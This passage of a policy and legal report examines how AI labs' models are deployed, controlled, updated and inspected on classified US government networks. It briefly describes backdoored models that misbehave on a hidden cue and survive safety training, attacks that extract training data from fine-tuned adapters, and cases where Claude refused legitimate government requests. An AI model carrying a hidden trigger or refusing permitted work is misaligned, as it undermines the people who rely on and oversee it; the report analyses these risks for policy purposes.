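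Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company that served as the integrator, combining other firms' technology into a finished system. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude through this partnership since November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, an earlier order in the California case. Palantir's platform ran in a cloud approved for information classified up to Secret. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partners' platforms.

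An integrator might install the example lab's weights on machines it rents, or it might only pass requests to a copy that the cloud provider hosts. In either case, the integrator designs what users see and can replace one lab's model with another's. The Pentagon made such a switch on Maven, a military system that Palantir runs. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven had switched away from Claude months earlier, as Vincent reported. He said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had an interest in praising the replacements, but the switch shows how little leverage a lab may have once an integrator stands between it and the users.

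This is also the clearest public evidence that xAI's models run on a system for classified work, although it is unclear from Michael's remarks who holds Grok's weights.

The government has the most control when it owns the machines, as at Los Alamos, where OpenAI's o3 has run on the Venado supercomputer since August 2025. If the example lab's copy were on such a machine, the government's administrators could keep it running for years, even if the lab found a dangerous flaw and withdrew the model from all its other customers. They could also let another office use it without the lab noticing.

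Google sells something close to this layout. Its air-gapped cloud is a set of server racks that a customer can install in its own building with no connection to Google. Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in August 2025. The customer can choose a contractor to operate the system. Public accounts of Google's May 2026 agreement with the Pentagon don't show whether the military runs Gemini this way.

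Microsoft's GPT-4 was on a classified network about six months before the Palantir deployment of Claude in late 2024, though news reports often describe Claude as the first or only large language model on such networks. Scientific American called Claude the first "by public accounts", based on the Palantir deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the narrower claim that his was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks, according to Free Press Journal's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*. That could be true, because Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran GPT-4. The Decoder wrote in February 2026 that Claude was the only one of the four big labs' chatbots on classified networks, which can be right only if Los Alamos and Microsoft's cloud are excluded.

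### Moving updates in and logs out

New weights can enter an isolated network on a physical drive or through a link that carries data in only one direction. Security staff scan the file and compare its digital fingerprint with the one the lab supplied, to make sure nobody changed it on the way. The copying itself is quick and would take about 2 hours and 15 minutes for the example lab's terabyte at 1 gigabit per second.

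Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, the cloud providers and the department check its security and evaluate it separately, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these tests, although it responds to the department's comments. Anthropic can't patch a model as it would ordinary software, so each new Claude model replaces the old one completely. Any delay in testing leaves classified users with the old version and its known faults.

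Sending information out is much harder than bringing it in, because a log of prompts may reveal what an intelligence officer wanted to know. Someone with the right authority generally has to review information before it can move to a less secure network, so even a lab with cleared employees inside can learn only what the government lets them pass on. If the example lab's filter flags 200 requests in a week, its cleared staff might read all 200, while the colleagues who built the filter might receive only the total.

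Claude Gov's monitoring system recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the system couldn't block anything. The court's order therefore casts doubt on thezvi's account, in which Anthropic supplied filters and had engineers who could monitor requests. The court called the ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare "a purely contractual limit". OpenAI had claimed that other labs relied mainly on their usage policies in national security work. That seems largely fair for Claude Gov, though Anthropic also trained the model to behave in certain ways.

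### What the Anthropic litigation established

The dispute produced the most detailed public evidence so far about how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

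Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said that the company only provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and that after that it can't access, alter or shut down the model or read the prompts. The company made the same argument in an April filing in Washington, which denied that it had any kind of "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

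The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, discussed only the risks of model updates. In later filings, government lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" new version. The court accepted as undisputed that Anthropic has no access after deployment. No independent expert seems to have inspected the systems, so the finding rests on an Anthropic executive's sworn statement and the government's failure to contradict it. That is still fairly strong evidence, since the Pentagon and its contractors run those systems and had good reason to report a back door if they knew of one.

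The remaining worry about updates is technically reasonable. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained models to misbehave when given a hidden cue, and that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Testers who didn't know the cue could easily miss it. But any lab that supplies a model could do this, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic would. The court also noted that the government hadn't explained in its record why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to catch a bad update.

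A lab can also exert influence through training, which requires no secret access. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which have more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The court upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a different law, and its reasoning doesn't depend on access after deployment, according to a summary for contractors on Mondaq. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) confirms that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The two courts disagreed about how much the risk mattered legally, but neither found that Anthropic could access a classified system.

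Where a model runs affects how easily its lab can fix a disputed refusal. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. On an isolated network, the lab would probably have had to train a new model or persuade the host to change its settings, and then wait for approval.

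These findings concern Claude as Anthropic's partners ran it for the Pentagon and don't apply to every lab. If OpenAI really runs and updates its own filters on the classified system, it can block requests there, which Anthropic never could. The Pentagon therefore appears to have allowed OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had when officials accused Anthropic of seeking a veto.

A lab without access also can't check what happens to its weights when the relationship ends. The Pentagon's March 2026 order gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. Anthropic had offered to help with a transition, but it would still have to rely on the hosts to confirm that they had destroyed every copy of the weights.

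### Could encryption keep the host out?

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or crossing a network. But the machine must decrypt them to run the model, and an operator with enough control over the machine could then copy them from its memory. Some newer processors reduce this risk with encryption in use, which keeps data in memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside protected hardware, where even the machine's administrators can't read it.

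These processors can also prove what software they have loaded by signing a statement that identifies it, a process called hardware attestation. A separate key server compares this software with the version the lab approved and releases the decryption key only if they match. For the example lab, all thirteen processors that hold the model and the connections between them would need this protection.

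Such a system could stop an operator from copying the weights out of memory or loading a program that saves them to another disk. If the attestation includes the fingerprint of the weight file, the government could also confirm that the machine is running the same file that the Pentagon tested. This check can't show that the file is harmless, because a hidden behaviour from training would be in the tested copy too.

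Encryption wouldn't keep the host from turning the machine off, or stop users from collecting many of the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Someone with physical access may also defeat the hardware protection. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from some of the latest protected processors. This matters most when the government owns the machines, since its technicians can open them. Google and Nvidia promote this kind of protection for Gemini on Google's air-gapped cloud, where the machines may be in the customer's own building.

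The two sides would also have to agree on who runs the key server, which has to be inside the isolated network. If the example lab's cleared staff ran it, they could refuse to release the key the next time the machines restarted, which would give the lab the kill switch that Anthropic said it didn't have. If the government ran it, officials could approve their own software and use it to read the weights. The server could require consent from both, but then either side could stop the model from restarting, and the Pentagon might well refuse to depend on such a system during a war.

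## When a model trained on classified data becomes classified

A language model can summarise a Secret report without changing its weights, although the software around the model may keep a log of the report. Training does change the weights, and a model trained on Secret reports may later repeat parts of them.

In March 2026, Pentagon officials were discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that each lab would train a copy of its model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and lab employees with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials wanted to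 try the idea first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It isn't publicly clear whether any lab has started.

### What the government can classify

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by ISOO, which oversees the classification system.

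To classify new information, officials must describe the damage its disclosure would cause. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as weapons, intelligence or technology related to national security. Finally, the government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. This last condition normally excludes a model that a lab trains with its own money for commercial customers.

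A lab's employees can only classify information derivatively. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they do this when they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" information that is already classified. Weights that encode a Secret report would probably count as a new form of it, although whoever wrote the rule presumably had documents in mind.

It is harder to tell whether a particular set of weights does encode the report. A model trained on a million Secret messages might learn the military's abbreviations without retaining any of the messages. Nobody can mark which numbers in a weight file are Secret, as an employee can with the paragraphs of a document.

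It is unclear whether the government has issued general guidance on marking models. A contract's security guidance could settle in advance how to mark a model, and a lab that receives a classified contract without this guidance must ask for it. If the lab thinks officials have classified a model unnecessarily, it can challenge the decision in writing. If it gets no answer within 120 days, a long wait for a lab that replaces its models several times a year, it can appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. It must protect the model as classified in the meantime.

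Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately, and if that new information meets the usual tests. Training a model on unclassified data could have the same effect as compiling it. For instance, a model trained on a year of routine navy fuel orders might reveal where the navy's ships are going next. The orders belong to the government, so the ownership condition would be met.

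Nuclear weapons data comes under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has classified it and the government doesn't own it. The Department of Energy can classify such data even when a private party generated it. A lab with no government contract could therefore hold restricted data if its model produced a bomb design. It seems untested whether a model that could produce such a design, but hasn't, already counts as restricted data. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to build a filter to keep its model from answering dangerous nuclear questions.

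### The example lab's adapter

Suppose the example lab trains its model on Secret radar reports and stores the changes in a separate adapter, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices. If one of these, W, is 16,384 numbers wide and 16,384 high, it contains about 268 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin matrices instead: B, which is 16,384 by 16, and A, which is 16 by 16,384. It multiplies them together, scales the result by a fixed factor s and adds it to the original:

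W′ = W + sBA

The adapter has rank 16, so the two thin matrices contain 2 × 16 × 16,384 = 524,288 numbers in total. If the lab does this for 480 matrices, the adapter has about 252 million parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, it takes up 0.5 gigabytes, one two-thousandth of the model's size.

The lab can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model by adding its changes to the original weights. The merged model is still 1 terabyte, but about a quarter of its numbers are different. Merging doesn't hide the adapter, because anyone with the original weights, which always includes the lab, can subtract them from the merged weights and recover the changes, apart from small rounding errors.

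### Can an adapter give its training data away?

At 2 bits per parameter, the example lab's adapter could hold about 63 megabytes, roughly the plain text of 60 long books. That rate is the low end of the range reported in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026), whose main tests found that adapters trained on random sequences stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. A model can predict random sequences better than chance only by memorising them. The estimate for the example lab is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters and the lab's has more than 300 times as many.

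How much information a model stores depends heavily on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues also planted random codes in a set of personnel records and trained the same adapter in two ways. With ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the given answers, the adapter stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. It stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once in the training set, but 23.8 bits if the code appeared 16 times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model produces itself, the adapter stored none of the codes because the model hardly ever guessed them.

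An attacker can't necessarily extract everything an adapter stores, but Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues recovered a good deal in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026). They adapted four models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters to each of five sets of invented facts, producing 20 adapted models. Their attack starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", so the attacker doesn't need to know what the model was taught. At each step, it scores possible next words by doubling their log-probability under the adapted model and subtracting their log-probability under the original, so words that the training made more likely score higher.

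An AI grader, which required several exact names, numbers or other details, gave the results an average of at least 4 out of 5 in 16 of the 20 cases. The models also kept mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert added to many of the training documents by the AI that wrote them. A model trained on intelligence reports might similarly reveal an informant's name that nobody meant it to learn. However, each model had trained on documents about one narrow topic, which probably made the facts easier to recover than if it had trained on a large and varied collection.

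However, Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying of training data by models trained with rank-16 adapters. They trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers and generated 1,000 samples from each. When they trained all the weights of the smallest model on data repeated 20 times, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50%, but with an adapter it stayed close to zero.

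The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Wang and Li looked only at what the adapted model wrote, without comparing it with the original model's output. Their adapters also changed only the attention layers, and Tan and colleagues found that adapters of the same size on other layers store at least 1.5 times as much. A security official would have to plan for the better attack, and for future attacks, because a stolen file can be attacked for years.

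Someone who can't recover a single sentence of a model's training data may still learn what the data was about, and for some classified projects the subject is itself secret. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues used a model's weights before and after training to find public documents that could stand in for the training data. On a news-sorting task, training on these documents gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and a benchmark of 88%. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that an adapter's general subject can be inferred from the model's answers to neutral prompts, though the experiment used a single small model.

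Together, these experiments give officials good reason to treat an adapter trained on Secret data as Secret unless a review shows otherwise, though they don't show that every such adapter leaks.

Leaks can also happen inside the government, because a model's weights have no way to check who is using them. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, warned that a model shared between offices could reveal secrets to users without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

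Retrieval avoids much of this problem. The documents stay in a database, and the software gives the model only those that the user has permission to see. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* quotes this argument from the head of Unstructured, which sells AI tools for sensitive data. He has an obvious interest, but the argument seems right. But retrieval doesn't teach a model new skills, such as recognising a radar from its signal, so some projects will still need training.

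### What can go back to the lab

| Item | Likely status | Who may hold it | Can the lab have it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, 1 TB | An unclassified trade secret, although officials would handle the copy in the cloud as Secret | The lab, and whoever hosts the copy | It has the original, but probably can't recover the copy |
| Adapter, 0.5 GB | Secret, unless a review finds nothing classified in it | Cleared people who need it, on systems approved for Secret | Only on a system of its own approved for Secret |
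| Merged model, 1 TB | Secret, for the same reason | The same people | On the same condition |
| Prompts | As secret as the information in them | Cleared users, and lab staff who need them | Outside a classified system, only after review |
| Outputs | As secret as the information they reveal | The same people | Outside a classified system, only after review |
| Evaluation scores | Often unclassified, unless they reveal a military capability or weakness | Depends on the review | Often, after review |

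The scores are an example of compilation. Suppose cleared staff test the adapted model on 50 types of radar. An enemy would learn very little from an overall accuracy of 91%, but could tell from the 50 separate scores which radars the US military has trouble recognising. The lab's uncleared engineers might therefore see only the overall score.

Keeping the adapter separate is better for both sides. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors are to put classified information in an addendum, where possible, if it makes up only a small part of an unclassified document. An adapter is much like such an addendum. If officials decide to lock it away or destroy it, they can still use the original model. If the lab merges the two, it has a terabyte of Secret weights instead of half a gigabyte.

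Even if the contract gives the lab the rights to the adapter, officials can still classify it, because the lab produced it for the government from the government's data. When the contract ends, the lab must return whatever the government provided and hand over whatever the government was due to receive. Unless officials object, the lab can keep copies of government material for two years, but only if it has approved storage.

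So the government may have custody of an improved version of the lab's model that 2,850 of the lab's 3,000 employees can't open. But an adapter works only with the weights it was trained for, so the lab's next model will need a new one, and the government would probably need the lab's cleared engineers to train it.

### When classified data gets into the wrong training run

Classified data could also end up in the lab's commercial model by accident. An engineer might copy the wrong folder, or a log from the Secret-level cloud might reach the lab's ordinary network without a proper review.

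The lab might even collect classified documents from the public internet. Leaked information remains classified, and contractors must keep protecting it. If an employee downloads leaked material, the company must notify its security agency, usually DCSA. Labs train their models on huge collections of web pages, which very likely include some leaked documents, such as the diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2010. The notification rule mentions employees but not automated crawlers, so it is unclear how it applies to material that crawlers collect. The government is not publicly known to have treated a commercial model as classified for this reason.

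A lab with a clearance must report any suspected compromise of classified information. Security staff then usually isolate the affected machines, trace the copies and erase them. If classified data entered a training run by mistake, they would have to look for copies in the dataset, its backups, every version of the weights saved since then, and any model trained from those versions.

Suppose a batch of Secret reports enters the example lab's training data on day 40 of a 100-day run, and someone notices on day 90. Deleting the reports from the dataset doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The safe remedy is to go back to the weights saved before day 40 and repeat about 50 days of training, which could cost tens of millions of dollars.

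A lab can't rely on further training on other data to make the secrets unrecoverable, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Sleeping Secrets*. They taught six models a set of real people's email addresses, then trained the models on unrelated text until the addresses became harder to extract. Next they had each model guess some addresses and trained it on the guesses it was most confident about. This raised the share of 100 target addresses that the models gave correctly by 6 to 21 percentage points, even though the researchers supplied no genuine addresses at this stage. A similar model that had never been trained on the targets showed no gain, so the information had apparently survived in the others. Explicit "unlearning", which trains a model not to produce particular information, sharply weakened the attack, though a failed attack doesn't prove that the information is gone.

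How much the lab should do depends on how much classified text entered the training data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes an attack that extracted training text word for word from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at a rate of up to 22.2%, without prior knowledge of the data. But models memorise repeated text much more readily than text that appears once. If a single report had appeared once among trillions of words, officials could reasonably test the model and accept the remaining risk. That would be harder to justify if the data had included thousands of near-identical reports.

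The government, not the lab, would decide whether a model trained on classified data is itself classified. If a contractor believes that material it has developed outside a classified contract may be classified, it has to protect that material as classified until an agency decides. This could mean withdrawing a commercial model with millions of users from sale, since the rule has no exception for material worth billions of dollars. A three-month wait for a decision could seriously harm the lab even if no official threatened it, so a lab that trains on classified data has good reason to keep that work entirely separate from its commercial training.

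### Should the weights of frontier models be classified?

Some people argue that the most capable models are too dangerous to protect with commercial security alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the most advanced AI research would have to move to secure government sites. Later that year, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified parts of physics. Andreessen, who opposed the idea, didn't name the officials.

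The case for classifying weights is that a hostile state could immediately use a stolen model with strong hacking capabilities, and officials could easily describe the damage. Classification would bring background checks, accredited storage and criminal penalties for leaks, all of which go further than a typical company's trade-secret protection.

An ordinary commercial model doesn't seem to meet the current order's ownership condition. The rule on contractors' own material also requires such material to incorporate classified information the contractor had already received, and commercial weights normally don't. Officials would have a much better case if the government had paid for the model from the start.

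The president could rewrite the order, but a lab would probably sue, arguing that the government had taken its property without compensation and restricted its speech. Congress passed laws to control private nuclear research and to keep some inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the inventor can claim compensation. The act wouldn't cover a lab's weights if the lab never applied for a patent on them.

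The practical objections are at least as serious. If the weights were Secret, the example lab could let only cleared people handle them, and most of its researchers have no clearance. It would also need accredited data centres for its whole commercial service. Policy has also been moving toward wider access. The June 2026 executive order encourages labs to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Many of those operators' staff presumably have no clearances.

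A narrower version would classify the weight file but not the model's answers. Encryption provides a precedent. The military uses classified keys to send messages over public networks, and the encrypted messages are not themselves classified. Classifying only the weights would let a lab keep serving ordinary customers, though they could still collect the answers and train an imitation on them. The lab would also need permission to hire anyone who works with the weights, which would give officials more leverage over it than any contract described so far.

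Most of the benefit seems available without classification. Congress could require particular safeguards for the most capable models, including vetting for the few employees who can copy the weights, without restricting the rest of the lab. It would still have to define which models count, which is harder than defining a bomb design because a model that only one lab can build this year may be free to download two years later.

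## What government inspectors may see and demand

A lab's commercial model weights are normally unclassified, but government inspectors may enter the buildings where the lab stores them. The lab agrees to this in the security agreement it signs to get a facility clearance, and it can keep the clearance only if it takes part in DCSA's security reviews.

### From notice to rating

DCSA first reviews a company within 15 months of granting its clearance, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), a manual for the officials who run the programme. It then returns every 12 months if the company holds classified material or is under a foreign-ownership measure, and every 18 months otherwise. DCSA can schedule a review earlier or later depending on risk. GAO reported that, as of January 2026, Pentagon officials were considering longer intervals for some companies.

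DCSA usually announces a visit but can arrive without notice. The main visitor is an industrial security representative, who checks procedures and interviews staff. If the company has classified computers, an information systems specialist may come too. One representative can review a small site with no classified material in a day. Reviewing a large company takes longer, though the manual normally limits a review to 30 days from the first briefing to the last.

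The reviewers check whether the company has fixed earlier problems. They also look at:

- changes in ownership and key managers, the resolutions excluding directors, and the form on foreign interests
- whether each cleared employee still needs a clearance and knows the rules
- whether the company reports adverse information and runs a working insider-threat programme
- whether subcontractors have the right clearances and instructions

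DCSA staff also follow the company's work on a classified contract from start to finish and discuss with the company how a spy might try to access it. If a lab answers candidly, officials could learn which parts of its technology it considers most worth stealing.

After inspecting a company, DCSA gives it one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. "Marginal" means that a serious weakness could eventually expose classified information. "Unsatisfactory" means that the company has lost, or is about to lose, the ability to protect it. In both cases DCSA informs the agencies whose contracts are affected. It checks the company's progress within 120 days of a marginal rating and 30 days of an unsatisfactory one.

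According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, 99% of facilities broadly conform to the rules, which earns them at least a satisfactory rating. Higher ratings depend partly on management support and cooperation with other security professionals, so a lab that wants a higher rating has some reason to answer questions it could decline.

### Interviews, records and the yearly certificate

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the lab to arrange private interviews for security reviews as well as background checks. In security reviews, too, this duty covers staff without clearances, although the Pentagon's manual emphasises interviews with cleared staff. Officials may also send credentialed contractors in their place.

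The duty to hand over records is narrower because it covers only records about a person under investigation, who may be a former employee, a consultant or a visitor. But the lab must provide the usual personnel and security files and "any other records" about that person. If investigators suspect an engineer of leaking secrets, those records could include logs of every model file she opened, which would reveal something about how the lab controls access to its weights.

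The lab must inspect itself at least once a year. It reviews its classified work, computers and insider-threat programme, and a sample of the classification markings its staff have applied. It keeps a written report for DCSA to read at the next review. Its senior management official then certifies that the inspection took place, that the lab has corrected any problems and briefed its other key managers, and that management fully supports the security programme.

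These certificates are not always reliable. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's field staff, and participants in six said that a poor self-inspection usually indicates security problems. Some described companies that "pencil whip" the exercise, filling in the form without doing the work. DCSA learns little about a lab's technology from the certificate, but the official who signed it can't easily blame a subordinate later.

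### How far "all areas and receptacles" reaches

During a review, DCSA may examine the lab's employees and "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". Read literally, that wording includes a data centre where nobody has ever handled classified information. Inspectors must try to avoid unnecessary intrusion into personal belongings, and a company representative must be present when they look inside containers that aren't approved for classified material.

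These safeguards make most sense for bags and filing cabinets, where someone might have left a Secret document. The rule doesn't define "receptacles", so it is unclear whether a server or a disk is one. It gives inspectors the power to examine, but doesn't mention any power to copy or remove the lab's files.

The stated purpose of a review is to verify that the company protects classified information and follows the rule. The security agreement published by the Department of Defense (2020) is narrower still, letting officials review, "at reasonable intervals", the procedures, methods and facilities that the company uses to comply. A lab could cite this to keep inspectors away from its commercial work. DCSA could reply that the agreement incorporates the whole rule, including the broad wording, and lets the government revise the rule when national security requires it.

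The lab seems to have the better argument. If the broad wording had no limit, a company that cleared 150 people for one project would open all its trade secrets to inspection. The strength of the argument depends on what the inspector wants to see.

**Unclassified weights.** Examining a commercial model's weights wouldn't help an inspector check whether Secret documents are safe. But if classified data may have entered the model's training, DCSA would have good reason to ask for the training records and a list of every copy of the model, and perhaps to examine the weights.

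**Training code.** An inspector has even less reason to read training code, unless the lab has installed it on a classified system. In that case, the specialist may need to check what it does.

**The commercial cluster's security design.** DCSA has a stronger case here. The lab's insider-threat programme has to use cybersecurity records, so an inspector can reasonably ask how the lab would notice a cleared engineer copying large files. A full answer would describe how the lab monitors the computers that hold its best models. But under the rule, harm to a company's own information counts as an insider threat only to the extent that it affects the company's duty to protect classified information. The lab could therefore explain how it monitors its cleared employees without handing over a diagram of the whole network.

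DCSA may also assess how the lab protects controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled drawings, if a classified contract involves it and DCSA has explained its criteria in advance. Inspectors could therefore examine the lab's ordinary computers. However, the definition of controlled unclassified information excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither got from the government nor created for it. These assessments therefore don't cover the commercial weights, but they could cover a model that the lab has fine-tuned on such drawings for the Pentagon.

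Labs find it harder to keep inspectors away from commercial work when it shares buildings or networks with classified work. If a classified room depends on the building's guards, badge readers and cameras, DCSA can count them as part of the room's protection and will want to know whether they work. A parent and subsidiary in the same building can share security services under a written agreement that DCSA approves, but the parent's guards and access records then become relevant to the subsidiary's review. A lab that uses the same administrators for its Pentagon project and its commercial cluster would struggle to argue that the cluster is irrelevant to a review.

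A separate building and separate administrator accounts would give the lab a much clearer boundary. Even then, DCSA can review a parent company that has excluded itself from classified information. The Department of Defense's manual provides for this review alongside the subsidiary's, with a visit if DCSA identifies a particular risk.

The rules require a lab to admit inspectors, let them look around and arrange interviews. It is unclear whether inspectors can insist on reading unclassified technical files that have no clear connection to classified work. A lab that disagrees with DCSA can request an interpretation of the rule, but the request goes to the security agency responsible for the lab, usually the Pentagon. It can also complain to ISOO, the office that oversees the programme. A lab that refuses risks its clearance, so in practice whether it hands over the files may depend on how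 much it needs the classified work.

### After a cyberattack

A lab with a classified Pentagon contract must immediately report any cyber incident on a system approved for classified information. The report must describe the attackers' method, include a sample of any malicious software the lab has isolated, and summarise the Pentagon information that may be compromised. The lab's contracts determine what it must report about unclassified systems.

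Pentagon staff can then ask for any further equipment or information they need for their own forensic analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the lab to provide this access only for determining whether the attackers took information created by or for the Pentagon and, if so, what they took.

This limit may not keep investigators away from commercial systems. Suppose hackers break into the example lab's office network, which holds unclassified Pentagon test data, and from there reach the commercial cluster. Investigators might need the cluster's traffic logs and copies of its disks to find out whether the test data left through it. They would see how the lab protects its models, and one of the disks might contain the weights.

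If the hackers stole only commercial weights, from a cluster that held no Pentagon data and had no connection to any, the lab would have a good argument for refusing access under this provision. It would still have to convince the Pentagon that no connection existed, and the logs would be the obvious evidence. The statutes and standard contract clause behind the provision may not contain the same limit, so the lab's lawyers would need to check the clause in its own contract before relying on the regulation.

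### How much DCSA can inspect

DCSA has broad powers but a small staff. GAO reports that DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, 329 of them in the field, and spent $163.2 million on that work. There are more than 12,500 cleared facilities, or about 38 for each field employee.

DCSA completed 4,634 reviews that year. At that rate, visiting every facility once would take 2.7 years, compared with the 12 or 18 months in the manual. In fiscal year 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review, and DCSA completed around a third of the required reviews.

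DCSA proposed hiring 230 more representatives and 164 more information-system specialists, but the Pentagon didn't adopt the plan. The workforce still grew by 76 people in 2025, though 42 of them went to headquarters, partly to prepare for ownership reviews of companies with unclassified contracts.

Most findings are security lapses rather than espionage. DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. Companies reported most of these themselves, typically because classified information had reached an unclassified computer. In September 2025 there were also 1,032 unresolved weaknesses in companies' security programmes. Procedures accounted for 22% of these, training for 20% and the security of information systems for only 11%.

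The 99% satisfactory rate is weaker evidence of good security than it sounds, because DCSA hasn't recently visited many of the facilities. Its officials told GAO that for every year they delay a review, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses.

DCSA would probably pay more attention to an AI lab than to the average contractor, since it gives priority to companies with important technologies that foreign adversaries target. DCSA's representatives may still learn little about the lab's models. Their mandatory training covers the programme's rules and DCSA's procedures, and probably few of them could judge a lab's training code if they saw it.

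### Losing the clearance

DCSA can invalidate a company's clearance not only because of foreign ownership but also when the company breaks the rules, or its circumstances change, in a way that affects its ability to protect classified information. While the company corrects the problem, it can continue its existing classified contracts if the agencies that awarded them agree, but it can't win new ones.

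If the company can't or won't correct the problem, DCSA can revoke its clearance. The company must then return all its classified material to the contracting agency or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. This duty doesn't cover its unclassified model weights. GAO gives no figures for how often DCSA uses either sanction, so it's hard to tell how seriously a lab should take the threat.

A lab can also choose to end its security agreement by giving 30 days' notice. But the terms of the Department of Defense's agreement continue to apply for as long as the lab has classified information, so it couldn't avoid a review by ending the agreement while it still held some.

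### The example lab, with and without classified material

At first the example lab stores nothing classified in its own buildings, and its 150 cleared employees use the Secret-level cloud from a partner's premises. Now suppose the lab installs its own classified server to run the model it adapted on Secret radar reports.

| | Nothing classified on site | Classified server on site |
|---|---|---|
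| Baseline interval | Probably 12 months, because of the board resolution on the Gulf fund | 12 months |
| Likely visitors | An industrial security representative | The representative and an information-system specialist |
| Main checks | Ownership, managers, training, reporting, interviews | The same, plus storage, visitors, computers, copying and destruction |
| Weights within the review | Normally none | The copy on the server |
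| Material to return after revocation | Normally none | Everything classified on the server |

Even without the server, the example lab probably wouldn't qualify for a remote review. DCSA has a centre that does these reviews for facilities with no classified material, staffed in June 2025 by 11 civil servants and 47 contractors, but it doesn't take companies that are under foreign influence or support critical technology. On a visit, the representative would spend most of her time on files and interviews. She could ask to walk through the commercial data centre, but would learn little from looking at the racks.

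She also couldn't use the lab's review to inspect the terabyte the lab stores in the cloud, because the lab doesn't control those machines. DCSA would examine them when it reviewed the cloud provider. If the lab lost its clearance, its employees would lose access to the classified project, but the copy would stay where it was.

Once the lab has its own server, it must appoint a cleared employee to manage the system's security. The government's specialist can check who can open the weights, whether the lab has changed the system since the last visit, and how it destroys old copies. The lab would have little basis for arguing that the weights are outside the review, but the specialist doesn't need to run the model or copy the weights to check who has access.

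Revocation would harm the lab more in this case. Officials would probably treat the original weights on the server as Secret along with the radar adapter, and could demand the drives, which hold a complete, usable copy of the lab's commercial model. The lab could argue that the original weights are its own unclassified property, but it would be safer to agree in the contract, before installing the server, that the lab may destroy the drives itself while an official watches.

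## Investment and telecom security agreements with lasting government access

A lab that never handles classified information can still face government inspections on its premises if it takes foreign investment, which CFIUS can review, or applies for a telecommunications licence, on which another committee advises. In both cases, officials can hold up the investment or licence until the company accepts a security agreement, often with no end date. The agreement can cover the company's own unclassified technology, which DCSA's reviews mostly don't cover.

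### How CFIUS reviews a deal

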